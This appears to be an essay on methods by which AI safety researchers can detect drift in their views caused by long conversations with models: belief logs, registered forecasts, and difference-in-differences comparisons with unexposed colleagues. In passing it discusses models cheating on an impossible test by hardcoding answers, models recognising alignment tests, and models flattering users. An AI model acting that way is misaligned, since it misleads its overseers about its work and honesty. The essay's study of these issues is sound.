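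| Second reason | Nobody can reliably find a hidden aim inside a model. | The models I use explain their mistakes openly when I ask. |
| Third reason | People could not recover from a large failure. | Most failures will appear early, in small forms that developers can fix. |
| What would change it | Three teams find planted aims in blind tests: down to 18. A leading developer releases a model before finishing its own safety tests: up to 35. | An incident that developers cannot contain: up to 40. |
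| Exposure since last entry | First entry. About 40 hours in the previous three months, nearly all coding. | About 210 hours: 160 coding, 35 drafting, 15 discussing AI risk. |
| Previous credence, from memory | None | 27% |

The numbers alone give little cause for concern. Four points is a small fall, each figure lies within the other entry's range, and a person might easily give answers four points apart in the same week. If the researcher had relied on memory, the fall would have seemed to be only one point.

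Comparing the reasons gives a different impression. In January, the researcher wrote that a developer releasing a model before finishing its safety tests should raise the credence to 35. A developer did that in March, and the April entry mentions it. If nothing else had changed, the April figure should have been about 35, but it was nine points lower. Something else lowered the estimate by about as much as the March release raised it.

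The other reasons may help explain why the estimate fell. The January entry relied on the premise that nobody can reliably find a hidden aim inside a model, and it named the result that would weaken this premise. No team has produced that result, yet the April entry omits the premise. The researcher should ask whether they still believe it and, if so, why it no longer seems important enough to list. The April entry also replaces the assumption that people could not recover from a large failure with something close to its opposite.

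In April, the researcher also cites the candid replies of the models they use. This reason is suspect because it came from exposure to the models, and a candid reply is weak evidence that a model is safe.

The idea that most failures will appear early and small is harder to judge, but the researcher can try to trace where it came from. A search of transcripts and emails might find it first in mid-February, as one sentence in a model's comments on a draft, and then twice in the researcher's own messages to colleagues. This origin would not make the idea false, but the researcher would have a specific argument to examine and could discuss it with someone who has not spent the spring talking with the same model.

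A much larger fall could be less worrying if the researcher had named the reason for it in advance. For example, the April credence might have dropped 12 points, to 18, because three teams had found planted aims in blind tests.

This assumes the reasons in the log are the real ones. People can write down respectable reasons for a belief they hold for other reasons, and this cannot be detected from the log on the day. But because the January reasons are dated, the researcher cannot unknowingly replace them in April with reasons that better fit the new view.

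### Whether writing a view down changes it

A log might affect the beliefs it records. For example, a researcher who has written "30 per cent" might feel bound to defend that estimate and resist good evidence against it.

There is good evidence that writing can change a person's view. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a replication with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote an essay supporting a tuition increase, which they opposed, were more likely to change their attitude than students who wrote a neutral essay. It made no difference whether they chose to write the essay or the experimenters told them to.

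A log entry records what the researcher already thinks and, unlike an essay, does not have to persuade anyone. If the researcher turns a vague worry into a confident argument because that reads better, the entry starts to resemble an essay. Entries should therefore be short notes, with the doubts left in.

The experiments by Wolfe and Williams are mildly reassuring about whether recording a belief hardens it. Every participant had privately rated a belief once, weeks earlier, and those who read an opposing text still moved by more than 1.7 points on a nine-point scale. The rating clearly had not fixed their views in place, but neither experiment had a group that recorded nothing, so we can't tell whether they would have moved further without it.

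Publishing the entries would probably make hardening worse, though this is an inference about incentives that the experiments above did not test. A researcher who has announced a figure may have to explain any change to colleagues, funders and strangers online, so keeping the figure is easier. Others might feel pressure to report an interesting change. The remedy is to keep entries private, at least until the researcher has finished with the period they cover. A hash of each entry can preserve proof of its date.

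A related objection is that answering a question can create or change an attitude even when nobody tries to defend the answer. If some beliefs form only when someone asks for them, as Wolfe and Williams suggest, the first entry may create a belief as well as measure one. A researcher who had never put a number on AI risk might write 30 in January, think about the question more often because of it, and reach a different view by April because of keeping the log, without any influence from a model.

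Answering the log's questions may itself change a researcher's views, and the researcher can partly account for this in two ways. One is to treat the first entry as practice, write another a few weeks later, before any heavy exposure begins, and count changes from that entry. The other is to divide the claims into two sets, ideally on similar subjects, and answer one set monthly and the other twice a year. If the monthly claims move over half a year and the others don't, frequent asking is a possible cause. This check is rough with only a handful of claims. A better check would be to compare the researcher with colleagues who keep the same log without the same exposure, since the questions should affect them too.

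### Why entries need a fixed schedule

People who keep a diary without a schedule tend to write when something has happened. A researcher might add to the log after an alarming incident or an unusually impressive conversation, then leave it alone for two months. A log kept this way could miss the gradual drift it is meant to catch, because if a credence falls by an eighth of a point each working day, no single day will seem worth an entry.

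Wolfe and Williams propose that people generally do not monitor changes in their beliefs as they happen, and only try to reconstruct the old belief when asked. If that is right, a researcher who waits to feel a change before writing it down may wait indefinitely. A researcher who writes only after frightening news will record a series of temporary rises in concern, which could hide a slow overall fall.

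Entries are best written on dates fixed in advance, such as the first working day of each month, even when there seems to be nothing to report. A monthly entry with a full comparison of reasons every three months seems a sensible start, although this interval is a guess. Weekly entries would give more detail, but the researcher might remember last week's answer and repeat it. Fischhoff and Beyth faced this problem in the Nixon experiment and changed the order of the outcomes on the second questionnaire, so that students could not rely on remembering, say, that their last three answers had been zero. A researcher who logs several claims can shuffle them for the same reason.

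Entries written after striking events are still useful if the researcher marks them as extra and keeps them out of the regular series. If the researcher misses a scheduled date, they should mark the entry "missed" and not fill it in later, because an entry reconstructed three weeks late would rely on the same unreliable memory that the log is supposed to replace.

### Why a language model should not keep the log

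The log exists partly to check the influence of AI systems. Having one ask the questions each month, store the answers and explain what had changed would be convenient, but it could weaken that check. The views an AI system states can also shift over a conversation.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, had them talk or read at length, and then asked again. In one test, two models debated moral dilemmas and questions about safety for ten rounds. The shift rate in stated beliefs was 54.7 per cent for GPT-5 and 24.9 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-5's rate rose as high as 72.7 per cent when the other model used a persuasive technique. Much of the change in stated beliefs came early in the conversation, while changes in the models' actions kept growing.

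Reading had a smaller effect, but it changed the models' answers without anyone trying to persuade them. The models read up to 80,000 words by political writers and then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. The shift rates ranged from 6.7 per cent for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2 per cent for Grok 4. When the models instead searched the web and wrote their own reports, the rates were lower, at 10.8 per cent for Grok 4 and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.

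Newer models have replaced the ones in this study and may be steadier. Some of the shifts may have been reasonable responses to good arguments. But a record-keeper needs to apply the same standard in April as in January. If a model talks with the researcher for an hour before it compares the two entries, that conversation may affect its judgement, and the researcher could get their own recent opinions back as an apparently independent assessment.

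Starting a fresh session for each comparison would remove the earlier conversation, but the model might still flatter the researcher by calling the change thoughtful growth, and its interpretation would further expose the researcher to a model's views on the claim they are tracking. Having a model help write the entries is also risky, because a researcher who accepts its wording for their reasons could be influenced by it, as the writers were in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

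Most of the work doesn't need an AI model. A calendar can send the reminder, a plain text file can hold the entries, and a spreadsheet can plot the numbers. Comparing the reasons requires judgement, so the researcher can ask a colleague to read the two entries side by side and mark every premise that has been added, dropped or changed. If no colleague is available and the researcher decides to ask a model, they should write and timestamp their own comparison first.

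## Registering forecasts before a long session

A belief log can show that a researcher's credence fell from 30 to 26 per cent between January and April, and which reasons changed, but not how much any single conversation should have changed it. By April the researcher knows what the model did, and people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it. Before a session, the researcher can register what they expect to see and how far each possible result should move their credence. Afterwards, they can compare the actual shift with the one they had said the evidence would justify.

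The forecast should cover the outcomes the researcher doesn't expect as well as those they do, because people can make almost any behaviour fit their view afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this with a 1631 book by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Accusers took an imprisoned woman's fear as proof of guilt, but they also took a lack of fear as proof, because witches supposedly put on a bold front. Anyone who followed a single case heard only one of these arguments, so the flaw was easy to miss.

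A researcher who asks a model whether it might have harmful aims can end up less worried whatever it answers. They admire its candour if it answers that it might, and feel relieved if it answers that it doesn't. If they had written down both reactions before asking, they would probably have noticed that the question could not test anything.

### What to forecast

Before a session, the researcher can forecast what the model will do, how far their credence will move, and how trustworthy the model will seem afterwards. Suppose they plan a four-hour coding session with a model, and the project includes a test that can only be passed by cheating, for example by writing the expected answer into the code.

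A researcher might forecast the model's behaviour by writing, "There is a 64 per cent chance that the model's first summary will include the claim that this test cannot pass." Anyone can check this against the transcript, so this kind of forecast is the easiest to score.

A forecast about credence is conditional: "If the model reports the test, my credence that such models will stay honest should go from 20 to 25 per cent. If it doesn't, my credence should go to 11." The researcher can add a separate guess about where the credence will actually end up. If that guess differs from where the credence should end up, the researcher expects the session to influence them more or less than the evidence warrants.

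Trust in the model needs its own forecast because it affects how much the model's later answers will change the researcher's other beliefs. Suppose the researcher gives a new safety result a 20 per cent chance of being sound, and the model's answer is that it is sound. If the researcher thinks the model is right about such questions 60 per cent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, its answer multiplies the odds by 1.5 and should raise their estimate to 27 per cent. If they think it is right 90 per cent of the time, its answer multiplies the odds by nine and should raise their estimate to 69 per cent. An unsupported rise in trust could therefore shift many other beliefs, even if each later update looked reasonable.

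A researcher can test their trust in a model by predicting, before a session, how many of ten factual claims from the session they will accept without checking and how many will be true. Afterwards they pick ten claims at random, mark the ones they would accept, and only then check all ten. If they expected to accept six but accept nine, and five are true, their trust has grown more than the model's accuracy justifies. This check would help distinguish growing deference from a sensible response to a model's reliability, which the month-long misinformation study could not do.

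### Why a foreseeable shift is a warning

People who follow Bayes' rule cannot expect evidence to move them in a particular direction on average. To see why, let H be the claim and E something that may happen in the session. Either E will happen or it won't, so the probability of H is the probability that H and E are both true plus the probability that H is true and E is not. Each of these is the chance of the outcome multiplied by the probability of H given that outcome:

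P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

P(H | E) is the credence the person will have after seeing E, and P(H | not E) is the credence they will have if E doesn't happen. Their current credence, on the left-hand side, therefore equals the average of their possible later credences, on the right-hand side, weighted by how likely each is. This is the law of total expectation, which also holds for more than two outcomes.

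The rule is about the average shift, so a shift in one direction can still be more likely than a shift in the other. As Yudkowsky puts it, a strong chance of weak evidence one way must balance a weak chance of strong evidence the other way. A researcher who trusts a model may expect most sessions to reassure them slightly if a rare bad session would worry them a lot.

Suppose a researcher whose credence is 30 per cent says, "If I spend the spring with this model, I'll probably end up around 20", and can't think of any result that would raise it above 30. If they already have good reasons to be less worried, they should lower their credence today. Otherwise, they expect something besides evidence to move them. Someone on the way to a car showroom can similarly predict that they will want the car more after an hour with the salesman. That prediction doesn't give them a reason to want the car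 more now, but it does give them a reason not to sign anything that afternoon. The researcher has likewise predicted their own drift and can take precautions in advance.

This applies only to a person's expectations about their own beliefs. Someone else's expectation, like Alfour's about Dalrymple, might rest on evidence the person hasn't yet seen.

The rule also requires the person to have thought the possibilities through. According to *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), merely contemplating possible outcomes should not change a person's credences once they have completely specified the rival accounts of the world and given each a probability. Real researchers haven't done this, so while writing the forecast they may think of an explanation they had overlooked and change their credence before the session begins. The starting credence should therefore be the one they hold after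 writing the forecast.

### A worked example

For the coding session, let H be the claim that models trained by today's methods will stay honest with their operators when they become much more capable. The researcher's credence in H is 0.20. Let E be the event that the model reports the impossible test in its first summary.

The researcher gives E a probability of 0.8 if H is true, because an honest model would usually report the problem but might not notice it. They give E a probability of 0.6 if H is false, because a model that had only learned what users reward would often report the problem too, and might also suspect that it was being tested. According to METR's index of research notes, Girit, Hariharan and Shor found in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the environment looks fake.

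The chance of E is 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64. H accounts for 0.16 of that 0.64, so seeing E should move the credence in H to 0.25. The chance that E doesn't happen is 0.36, and H accounts for 0.04 of that, so not seeing E should move the credence to about 0.11.

| Result | Chance | Credence in H afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reports the test | 0.64 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
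| The model does not report it | 0.36 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.20 | 0 |

During the session, the model reports the test. The researcher then writes down a new credence in H, 0.45, before looking at the forecast.

The registered evidence should have raised the odds from 1:4 to 1:3. A credence of 0.45 is odds of 9:11, about 2.5 times what that evidence supports. To justify 0.45 by E alone, the researcher would have to put the chance of E if H was false at about 24 per cent, instead of the 60 per cent they wrote that morning.

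They now look through the transcript for anything else that could explain the excess. Suppose the model also corrected, unprompted, an earlier answer that the researcher had already accepted. They judge this to be 1.5 times as probable if H is true as if it is false, which would raise the odds from 1:3 to 1:2, a credence of 0.33. They must estimate this ratio assuming the model had already reported the test, because a model that admits one problem will probably admit another, whatever its reasons.

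This leaves a gap between 0.33 and 0.45. If nothing else in the transcript explains it, the researcher should treat it as suspect and work with 0.33 for now. The gap could be drift, or the researcher may have noticed something real that they can't yet describe, which is how Dalrymple regards much of his own evidence. To test the second possibility, they can work out how the model would behave if their impression were right and register that forecast before the next session.

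### Whether experts can predict their own shifts

The closest test of these conditional forecasts is McDiarmid (2021), *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, which surveyed 1,096 psychologists about published findings that other laboratories were about to replicate. They estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. A randomly chosen group also learned how the new studies would work and predicted how their confidence would change under various possible results. A year to a year and a half later, all the participants read summaries of the actual results and gave new estimates.

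One purpose of the predictions was to detect motivated reasoning. If psychologists said that a failed replication should greatly reduce their confidence, but their confidence hardly changed when one failed, a wish to keep the old belief would be a plausible explanation. A researcher who registers a forecast before talking with a model uses the same logic to look for influence from the conversation.

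The psychologists predicted their own shifts well, according to UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists' Beliefs in New Study* (2021), which summarises the published article. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but McDiarmid found that they moved less than a Bayesian calculation from their starting beliefs would require. A researcher can therefore match their forecast and still be wrong about how far the evidence should have moved them. Large departures from a forecast seem more informative, since these experts mostly changed their views as they had predicted.

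The psychologists in the study read short summaries of statistical results, so they had little chance to become attached to anything. They also changed their beliefs too little, whereas the concern about long exposure is that a researcher will change theirs too much. The study makes it plausible that experts can forecast how they will respond to evidence, but it didn't test whether a forecast would reveal the influence of months of conversation.

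McDiarmid also asked participants to judge the quality of the new studies before and after learning the results. Doubts about a study are more credible if a person raises them before knowing whether it supports their view. A researcher can apply this to a session by noting beforehand what would make it poor evidence, such as signs that the model has recognised the test. If they decide the task was unfair only after seeing a disappointing answer, they should give that objection less weight.

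### A trial with developers

A 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what registered forecasts can reveal about experts' impressions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The experimenters then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

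One task was to fix a function that counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes. The average over all the tasks can show whether AI helps, but a single result like this is weak evidence.

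| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |

These figures mean that the developers expected a task that takes an hour without AI to take about 46 minutes with it. Afterwards their estimate was about 48 minutes, but the measured effect implies about 71.

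The developers' forecast and their later estimate differ by only four percentage points, so the forecast would have looked almost right if Becker and colleagues had compared just those two. The developers had each spent roughly 15 hours on tasks that allowed AI, but they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken without AI. The experimenters could detect the error because they had a measure that did not depend on the developers' impressions.

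If a safety researcher forecasts "I will find this model honest" and then finds it honest, the match is weak evidence that the model is honest, because the forecast and the later opinion come from the same judgement and both can be wrong. Forecasts about trust or credence are therefore most useful alongside predictions that someone can check against the transcript.

The trial measured productivity, not views on risk. It shows that experienced people can misjudge how much an AI system is helping them, even while they use it. That they would also misjudge its effect on their opinions is an inference. The 19 per cent figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, and it relies on times that developers reported themselves. Becker and colleagues warn that it does not apply to all software work or to later models.

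METR's February 2026 update suggests that its earlier finding of a slowdown is out of date. It describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9 per cent. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they were withholding tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably added to the problem.

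Some of this selection may already have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The developer could believe that early models had slowed them down, but found this much harder to believe of the models available a few months later.

METR's May 2026 survey asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and corrected for it. Respondents also forecast that AI would multiply the value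 of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, and METR hopes to survey them again. But a second survey would only compare those forecasts with more self-reports, and in the first trial forecasts and self-reports agreed closely even though both were wrong.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helped compared with working without AI.

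### Surprises, guesses and vague wording

One objection to registering forecasts is that the most informative observations are often ones nobody foresaw. METR designed its second trial to measure completion times, but learned something important from the developers who refused to work without AI. Dalrymple had not foreseen that a Go program would change his mind. A researcher who updated only on registered outcomes would ignore this kind of evidence.

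A written list of surprises partly fixes this. During the session, the researcher notes each surprising event and its place in the transcript, and estimates how much more probable it was under H before choosing a new credence. In the worked example, if the model had corrected its earlier answer, the correction would have been on the list, and the researcher would not have had to search for it after finding a gap.

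These estimates are less reliable because the researcher makes them after several hours of exposure. An outside judge can read the listed passages and give their own estimates without seeing the researcher's new credence. If the researcher thinks an event is three times as probable under H and the judge thinks 1.2 times, they have a specific disagreement to discuss.

A second objection is that the likelihoods are guesses. Nobody knows that a model would report the impossible test 60 per cent of the time if H were false. But rough guesses can still expose a reported credence that is far too high. Suppose the researcher had put the probability of E anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 if H was true and from 0.4 to 0.7 if it was false. The credence after seeing E should then be between 0.20 and 0.36, so 0.45 would still be too high. A reported credence of 0.32 would fall within the range, and the researcher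 could not tell from the forecast whether it contained any drift.

A list of surprises would not fix this, and neither would an outside judge, who would also be guessing. Repeating the session would help only a little. If the model reported the impossible test in nine sessions out of ten, the researcher would learn that their overall estimate of 0.64 was probably too low, but not whether the likelihood of 0.8 or the one of 0.6 was wrong, because nobody yet knows whether H is true. Giving a range of likelihoods at least shows how much the conclusion depends on the guess.

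Vague wording is easier to fix. Almost any conversation could fulfil the forecast that "the model will come across as thoughtful", especially if the researcher likes the model by the end. An outside judge can read the forecast before the session and ask what would make it wrong, then score the transcript afterwards without knowing what the researcher concluded. The judge should be a person, for the same reasons that a model should not keep the log.

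Reactions to a METR report in November 2026 show that a forecast is easier to check when it includes a number. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this did not surprise him and that he had already made his major updates. He added that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Readers can compare Greenblatt's range with METR's estimate and see that it was too low. To check Mowshowitz's claim in the same way, they would need a figure he had published before the report.

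## Comparing oneself with colleagues who lacked the exposure

A registered forecast covers one session, but over six months a researcher also reads papers, follows the news and hears what colleagues think. If several laboratories publish encouraging safety results in that time, most people in the field may become less worried, whether or not they talk with models. A researcher whose credence falls from 30 to 18 per cent can't tell from their own log how much it would have fallen anyway. To find out, they need to know how much credences changed among colleagues who saw the same news and results but lacked the exposure.

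Several possible causes of Dalrymple's change in views coincided. A colleague who followed the same research and politics but didn't have the conversations might have ended up nearly as hopeful. If so, the conversations would look like a minor cause.

A comparison can also reveal drift when a researcher's credence stays the same. Suppose a serious incident raises the average credence of unexposed colleagues from 30 to 40 per cent, while a researcher who has spent the spring working with a model writes 30 in every entry. The researcher's log alone would look reassuring, but the comparison suggests that something cancelled the incident's effect on the researcher.

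### Proposals for a reserve

Vendrov called the researchers he wanted to keep away from models a "strategic reserve". They would be a hedge against what Dalrymple, in the dialogue with Alfour, called "memetic compromise". He seems to mean that ideas from the models could take hold in people's thinking and spread.

He also had a political reason. He thinks people should have a say in which conception of goodness AI systems adopt, and that the process would be more legitimate if some participants had not been influenced by models. Ideally, these people would be very moral and mentally healthy. Alfour replied that it is hard to judge who is very moral.

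Neither Vendrov nor Dalrymple worked out how large the reserve should be. One person who responded to Vendrov thought a noticeable percentage of researchers would be better than one or two individuals. Another joked that the field needs a control group of bitter, misanthropic AI researchers.

The joke suggests that the reserve could also be used to measure how exposure affects everyone else, an idea Vendrov and Dalrymple did not develop. People who serve as a backup need little beyond sound judgement, but a comparison group also needs to have started with views like those of the exposed researchers, follow the same evidence and keep a log with the same claims. Bitter misanthropes might be a good backup, but they would be a poor control group because their views would probably have developed differently from other researchers' even without chatbots.

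### A paired colleague or an outside reader

Few researchers can set up a reserve, but most could ask one colleague for help. A paired colleague starts with similar views, reads the same papers and keeps the same log, but agrees not to discuss AI risk with a model for a few months. An outside reader only reads and comments on the researcher's log.

| | What they provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
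| Reserve | An average change to compare with, and judgement to fall back on | Its members may have been unusual from the start |
| Paired colleague | A second log that covers the same months and news | One person's views can change for many other reasons |
| Outside reader | An opinion on whether the reasons in the log support the change | Cannot show what the researcher would have believed without the exposure |

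In the invented log, the researcher's credence fell from 30 per cent in January to 26 per cent in April, although a developer had released a model before finishing its safety tests. Suppose a paired colleague also wrote 30 in January, but wrote 36 in April and cited that release. The two could discuss why the same event had raised one estimate and not the other. If the colleague's estimate had also fallen to 26, the cause would more likely be something that affected both of them than the researcher's conversations.

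An outside reader is easier to find because they don't have to give anything up. They are also more independent than the model itself, which a researcher might be tempted to question about its own influence. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case by challenging it in the chat. The more they pushed, the more strongly its replies defended the original answer. MIT Sloan recommends checking a model's output outside the chat. Although the study involved a business problem, a researcher who asks a model "have you made me too relaxed about AI?" could get a similarly one-sided defence.

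### The difference-in-differences calculation

With two groups of colleagues, a researcher can estimate the effect of exposure using a method that economists call difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the exposed group and subtracts the change in the unexposed group. Suppose both groups record their credence in an AI catastrophe in January and again in July, with these averages:

| | January | July | Change |
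|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed colleagues | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Unexposed colleagues | 32% | 28% | −4 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −8 points |

The fall of 12 points in the exposed group includes the effect of six months of news. The gap of 10 points between the groups in July includes the 2 points that already separated them in January. Subtracting one change from the other removes both problems:

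(18 − 30) − (28 − 32) = −12 − (−4) = −8

The calculation uses the unexposed group to estimate what would have happened to the exposed group without the models. If news and new results lowered the unexposed group's average by 4 points, they should have lowered the exposed group's by the same amount, from 30 to 26 per cent. The exposed group ended at 18, so exposure accounts for the remaining 8 points. This is correct only if the two groups' averages would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption known as parallel trends. The 8 points also include anything true that the exposed colleagues learned from the models, so they are not a measure of drift.

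Even if the assumption holds, a small comparison will be very imprecise. Suppose each group has five people, and individual changes within a group vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the difference (roughly, how far the estimate would typically stray from the true effect by chance) is then

√(10²/5 + 10²/5) = √40 ≈ 6.3 points

With so few people, the 95 per cent interval extends about 2.3 standard errors, or 14.6 points, either side of the estimate, from about −23 to +7. The result is compatible with exposure having a very large reassuring effect, having no effect, or making people slightly more worried.

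A comparison of ten colleagues could easily miss a real effect. If exposure lowered credences by 8 points, the interval would exclude zero only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take about 26 people in each group, probably from several organisations that had agreed on the wording of the claim. It would also help if people's changes varied less. With a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, the interval with five people in each group would run from about −15 to −1.

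These figures describe the average effect on a group. If exposure lowered the average by 8 points, it might have moved one researcher by 20 points and another not at all. A researcher can use the average as a rough first estimate of their own shift, then check their log for reasons they might differ from it.

### People choose their exposure

People who distrust AI may avoid using it, while people who find models impressive may talk with them often. Because the calculation compares changes in credence, it corrects for differences in starting credences but not for differences in the direction they were already heading. Suppose a researcher began to find AI less threatening in the autumn, and for that reason started talking with models more in January. The researcher's credence might have kept falling through the spring without any conversations, but the calculation would attribute that fall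 to exposure.

Selection continues after the comparison starts because, as Alfour noted, some people give up on models. An exposed group that includes only people still talking with models in July will have lost many of those whom the experience annoyed or alarmed.

A staggered start could deal with much of this problem. Suppose ten researchers want to begin an intensive project with a new model. They draw lots, and five start in January while the other five wait until April, serving as the comparison group until then. Because chance decided who started first, any initial difference in enthusiasm between the groups is due to chance. When the researchers compare results, they should count everyone in the group they drew. If someone starts in January and quits in disgust after two weeks, their April credence is still counted with those of the early starters.

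If the early starters fell by 8 points more than the others between January and April, and the late starters then show a similar extra fall after they begin, exposure becomes a more plausible cause. But by then the early starters have had three months with the model, so they can't serve as an unexposed comparison group. Including a few colleagues who never start would make the second comparison much cleaner.

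When random assignment is impossible, the researcher can match colleagues on their earlier log entries. A good match has a similar credence, similar reasons and a similar recent trend. Someone whose credence has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent since October should be matched with a colleague whose credence was also falling, not one who has written 30 every month. With only five people in each group, though, two trends can look alike by chance.

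The match should also use an average of several entries, because a single one may be unusual. Suppose a colleague's credence is normally about 45 per cent, but they write 30 in January after an encouraging conference. They then look like a perfect match for a researcher whose credence is steady at 30. By April the colleague may be back at 45 only because the effect of the conference has worn off, and the researcher will seem to have become less worried by comparison.

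Starting credences also matter because the same evidence can move them by different numbers of points. Suppose both groups see evidence that halves the odds of catastrophe. Someone who starts at 30 per cent should fall to about 17.6, a drop of 12.4 points, while someone who starts at 5 per cent should fall to about 2.6, a drop of 2.4. They have responded to the evidence in the same way, but the calculation would show a 10-point difference. If the groups start far apart, the researcher should compare the factors by which their odds have changed. In the main example, where the groups start close together, the odds fall by a factor of about 1.95 in the exposed group and 1.21 in the unexposed group, so the groups still differ on this measure.

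Exposure often comes with a new job. A researcher who joins an AI company gets more time with its models, but also new colleagues, a salary that depends on the company, and perhaps friends who believe in its plans. Anyone who compared that researcher with an academic would attribute the effects of all these changes to the models. Comparing people inside the same company who use its models for different amounts of time would be fairer, although people who barely use them are harder to find there.

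### What unexposed colleagues have missed

An unexposed colleague has not been influenced by the models, but also lacks the evidence that exposure provides. Dalrymple argues that many tests of models are hard to interpret without talking to the models. If he is right, part of the 8-point difference reflects discoveries that only the exposed group could have made.

The exposed researchers can reduce this gap by sharing what they found. Suppose a third group has no conversations with models but receives a monthly summary of the others' observations. Over the six months, the exposed group falls by 12 points, the summary group by 9, and the group with neither by 4. The summaries then account for 5 of the 8 points between the exposed group and the group with neither. The other 3 could come from drift, or from evidence that the exposed researchers noticed but could not put into a summary. Dalrymple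 says his own evidence is of this kind, so a third group might not settle whether he has drifted.

A shared transcript may persuade colleagues in the same way that the conversation persuaded the researcher. Argyle et al. (2025) tested four kinds of AI-generated message that argued against people's existing political views. All four changed attitudes compared with a control group. Neither interacting with the AI nor reading a tailored message was much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. These messages were written to persuade, unlike most of what a model writes for a safety researcher. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that only reading the transcript protects a colleague.

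A summary of behaviour is therefore safer than a transcript. For example, it might state that the model reported an impossible test in nine sessions out of ten and admitted a mistake without prompting in two. Someone other than the exposed researcher should write it, leaving out the model's explanations and any description of how the conversation felt. This also removes some evidence, since a model's explanation can be informative. One compromise is to give transcripts to half of the summary group and see whether their views change more than those of the rest, though this would require even more people.

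### Secondary exposure

Colleagues who never chat with models still read papers, memos and posts by people who do, and this secondary exposure makes the two groups more alike. In the main example, the unexposed group fell by 4 points. If 2 of those points came from colleagues repeating ideas they had picked up from models, then the news accounts for only 2 points, and the effect of exposure is 10 points instead of 8. If the models' influence had spread equally to everyone, the calculation would show no effect, even though both groups had drifted.

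Suppose the researcher with the invented log picked up an idea from a model, that most failures will appear early, and passed it on to the paired colleague. The colleague's April entry might then contain the same idea, and the researcher could mistake this for independent support, even though the idea came from the model in both cases.

One person who replied to Vendrov was worried enough about this to stop reading janus, whose exposure to models is as long as Dalrymple's. Of all the model output this commenter recalled having seen, janus had selected or spread a substantial share. The commenter decided to avoid janus's own writing as well, and suggested that someone highly resistant to manipulation could rewrite any useful ideas in it for others. The rewriter would need to preserve the argument without passing on the framing, which another commenter called an open problem.

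A more modest remedy is to label model-written text. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that readers care about the mind behind a text as well as its words, and that as of 2025 a model's text has no such mind behind it. It proposes a norm against sharing a model's text as if a person had written it, and advises people not to read text shared that way. With reliable labels, members of a comparison group could skip most model-written text, or at least record how much of it they had read.

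Labels won't identify an idea that a researcher absorbed from a model and then wrote up in their own words. The comparison group can partly avoid these ideas by including people from other institutions, who don't read the same internal memos or eat lunch with the exposed researchers. Everyone can also record their secondary exposure on the log's line for it. If the unexposed colleagues with the most secondary exposure have shifted the most, the true effect is probably larger than calculated.

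### Few researchers remain unexposed

A comparison group needs people who understand AI safety well but rarely use AI, and there may soon be few of them. METR's second trial had problems because many software developers were unwilling to work without AI, and its later report on Anthropic's progress suggests that people there use AI heavily. These findings don't show how many safety researchers avoid AI, but they suggest that few people at a leading laboratory would volunteer.

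Several people who replied to Vendrov were especially worried about laboratory staff. They pointed out that these employees may talk with models all day, including unreleased ones that outsiders can't examine, and are surrounded by colleagues who do the same. They were describing a risk and had not measured anyone's views. If they are right, secondary exposure will be highest where unexposed colleagues are hardest to find.

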